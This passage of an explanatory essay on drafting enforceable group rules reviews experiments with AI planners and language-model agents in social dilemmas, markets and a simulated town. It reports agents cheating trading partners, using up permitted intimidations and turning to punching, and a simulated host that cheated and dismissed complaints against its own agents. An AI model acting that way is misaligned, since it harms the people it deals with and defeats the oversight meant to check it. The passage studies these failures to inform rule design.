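In a follow-up, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), the players could exhaust the common fund. A planner had a pool of 200 units to allocate among four players over 40 rounds. Whatever the players returned grew by 40%, and they kept the rest. The researchers trained this planner to maximize the players' total earnings instead of votes.

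One of the schemes tested against the trained planner gave players money in proportion to what they had just returned. A player who returned nothing in one round got nothing in the next, and so could never return anything again. No game under this scheme ended with all four players still taking part. The trained planner also cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Its groups earned about 150% more than groups under the proportional scheme.

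The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitates the planner. It mixes equal shares with proportional ones, and the weight on equal shares depends on the size of the pool, *R*:

weight on equal shares = (*R* / 200)²²

The rule divides about 10% of the money equally when the pool holds 180 units, about 32% when it holds 190, and all of it when the pool is full. This makes the rule strict while money is short and forgiving once the pool has recovered. People earned slightly more under a retrained version of the planner, but they clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. Language models have an advantage here because they write rules in ordinary sentences, provided that those sentences describe what will really happen.

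### Two ways for a drafted rule to fail

A rule can fail because nobody is able to apply its penalty. A residents' association might adopt a 10% surcharge for late payment even though no officer is allowed to add it to a bill. Such a clause may do more harm than having no penalty, because members who believe they have dealt with late payment will stop looking for a solution. In the gridworld, the agents voted on halving a penalty that no agent had ever received.

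A rule can also fail when someone is able to apply the penalty but uses it on the wrong people or at the wrong time. Students in some cities punished generous members about as harshly as free riders. Even after contributing had begun to destroy value, the evolved public goods code still required agents to punish anyone who withheld tokens.

Making a rule enforceable can also make it easier to abuse. An association can make a clause enforceable by letting its treasurer add surcharges, but the treasurer could then use them to harass a neighbour. Adding enforcement powers to a draft improves it only if the draft also limits how people can use those powers.

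### Searching first and amending afterwards

Niranjani and colleagues suggest combining their two methods. An evolutionary search would produce the first set of rules, including enforcement that had worked in simulation, and the members would then amend the rules as conditions changed. The researchers present this as future work and have not tested it.

The plan depends on members noticing when a rule has gone wrong. At a multiplier of 0.75, six players who each contribute 10 tokens together lose 15 tokens a round. If their first vote comes after ten rounds, they will have lost 150 tokens before they can change the rule. They may not repeal it even then, since the deliberating groups contributed as much to a shrinking pot as to a growing one. Members could also weaken a penalty that was working.

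A condition written into the first draft would take effect sooner than an amendment. The evolved code could have required contributions only while each token in the pot returned more than one token to the group. An expiry date would have a similar effect on rules that bind people, because a power to punish would lapse unless the group renewed it, and no one would have to campaign for its repeal.

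### Contracts and mediators

Some groups may be able to avoid punishment altogether. Tewolde and colleagues tested other ways to sustain cooperation among six language models in four social dilemmas. In one, agents could agree on contracts, under which players pay one another depending on what they do. In another, they could hand their decisions to a mediator, which acts for them according to a published plan. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, average earnings were as follows:

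| Arrangement | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with partners' full history | 0.23 |
| Reputation, with partners' own actions only | 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

A contract can work much like a fine. In the three-player public goods game, each player earns 1.5 if all contribute, while a lone free rider earns 2 and leaves the others with 1 each. If a contract makes the free rider pay 0.5 to each of the others, the free rider ends up with 1, less than the 1.5 from contributing, and the others end up with 1.5 each. The payment compensates the other players and, unlike peer punishment, doesn't reduce the group's total earnings.

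The agents wrote these contracts and voted on them. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as withholding, whatever the others did. So assistant-trained models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, can write enforceable terms for a group they belong to when the task is to design payments and the game is certain to collect them. This is evidence against the idea that members are generally reluctant to bind one another. The researchers did not include peer punishment, so the result doesn't show that contracts work better.

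### A market in which punishment came last

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared these arrangements with punishment directly. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A trader could also cheat by taking its partner's goods and delivering nothing. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 programmed cheats in three batches. Honest agents earned these totals on average:

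| Arrangement | First 50 rounds, before any cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that completes both sides of a trade | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop and choose trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator with warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
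| Court that hears complaints for a fee | 206 | 852 |
| Peer punishment | 189 | 685 |

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing cheating works better than punishing it. The regulator complicates that conclusion, because it punished cheating and its market still earned more than the one with communication alone. It also spread earnings more evenly than the mediator did. The two worst arrangements made agents pay to enforce the rules, either by punishing others themselves or by filing a complaint.

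The market with peer punishment earned 41% less than the one with communication alone, even before the first cheat arrived. The researchers think peer punishment did badly because each agent left the punishing to others. But if hardly anyone had punished, the two markets should have earned about the same. Perhaps agents punished honest partners, or traded less because they feared punishment. The gap could also be due to chance, since the researchers ran each arrangement only once.

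Contracts did best in the first study but worse than communication alone in the second, a market where agents needed a separate contract for every exchange, with a proposal, a signature and a delivery. Agents using contracts completed fewer than a quarter as many trades, and they broke about a fifth of the contracts that came due. Contracts seem more useful for a large decision than for many small ones.

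### Blocking the breach, and who controls the block

In the simulated town of *Guardrails Between Agents*, software that refused every attempt to use the four criminal actions blocked 341 attempts in 18 runs, and no crime took place. When the software instead allowed a limited number of crimes of each type, agents in one run used up their allowed intimidations and switched to punching. The software also couldn't determine whether a permitted message was misleading.

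A mediator or a block helps only if whoever controls it is honest, and the host in the same town cheated. In ten other runs, the other organizations had to check an action against a shared record before it took effect, and the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions. The people who designed that record also ran the test.

Preventing people from breaking rules is harder than preventing software from doing so. A cooperative's booking system can refuse members who owe money, but no system can make a resident clean the kitchen. When a group can't prevent a breach, a deposit is often the next best choice, because the group already holds the money when the breach occurs.

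### An AI that punishes too readily

A drafter that proposes penalties at every opportunity could do more harm than one that hesitates to propose them. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the AI Economist, a program that learned to set taxes for simulated workers with the aim of raising both output and equality. It chose tax rates that few voters would accept, above 50% at every income level and up to 80% at lower incomes. Some language models are similarly severe and punish a slightly unequal split almost as often as a very unequal one.

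Severe penalties do more harm when detection makes mistakes. Suppose 10 of an association's 200 members break a rule. A monitoring system catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 190, which is 9 or 10 people. About half of the penalties then fall on members who did nothing wrong. This is a nuisance if the penalty is a reminder, but if it is expulsion, the association loses about as many members who followed the rule as members who broke it.

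A group can usually tighten a lenient rule once it sees contributions falling, but it can't easily win back somebody it wrongly expelled. That is a good reason for a drafter to start with light, reversible penalties, though not to leave enforcement vague. The players in the 2024 experiment did well under a planner that cut people off quickly and let them back in soon afterwards.

### Four checks on a drafted rule

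Anyone who receives a draft from an AI can ask who detects a breach, who acts on it, who pays and how a member can appeal. Here are the answers for four of the schemes:

| Scheme | Who detects | Who acts | Who pays | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberated gridworld code | The overseer, on paper | The overseer, which never did | The offender, on paper | None, though agents could claim two exemptions |
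| Evolved public goods code | Every player | Every other player | 1 token from each punisher, 3 from the target for each | None |
| Trained scheme for dividing the pot | The program | The program | The free rider | None, though players voted on the scheme afterwards |
| Marketplace court | The victim | An adjudicator with a public record of trades | 5 units from the offender, and a fee of 1 from the victim | None |

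A rule should name the record that will reveal a breach and the person who reads it. The less often breaches are detected, the larger the penalty has to be. *Guardrails Between Agents* reports that in New South Wales, legal action starts within 90 days for only about 21% of thefts from a person. If a breach led to a fine that rarely, the fine would have to be nearly five times the gain to make breaking the rule unprofitable.

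A rule should name the office that carries out the penalty, and whoever holds that office needs the practical means to do it. The easiest test is to invent a breach and follow it through the text, from the first missed payment until the penalty is collected. This would have exposed the problem in the gridworld code within minutes. A public body that drafts rules with a language model should also keep its prompts and every version of the text, so that people can later tell whether the model left out a sanction or an official removed it.

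Victims will rarely enforce a rule if doing so is expensive for them. In the marketplace court, a victim paid 1 unit to file a complaint and received 3 if it succeeded, for a net gain of 2. If it failed, the victim also paid a fine of 2, for a total loss of 3. Filing was therefore worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 60%. A group that wants members to report breaches could refund the fee for any complaint made in good faith and fine only deliberate lies.

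**How can a member appeal?** None of the four schemes includes a way to appeal. Someone other than the person who imposed the penalty should hear the appeal, and the member should be able to see the evidence. The cheating host in the simulated town could dismiss every complaint because it judged the cases against its own agents. A serious penalty such as expulsion should wait until the appeal is over, but a small fine can take effect at once if the group will refund it after a successful appeal.
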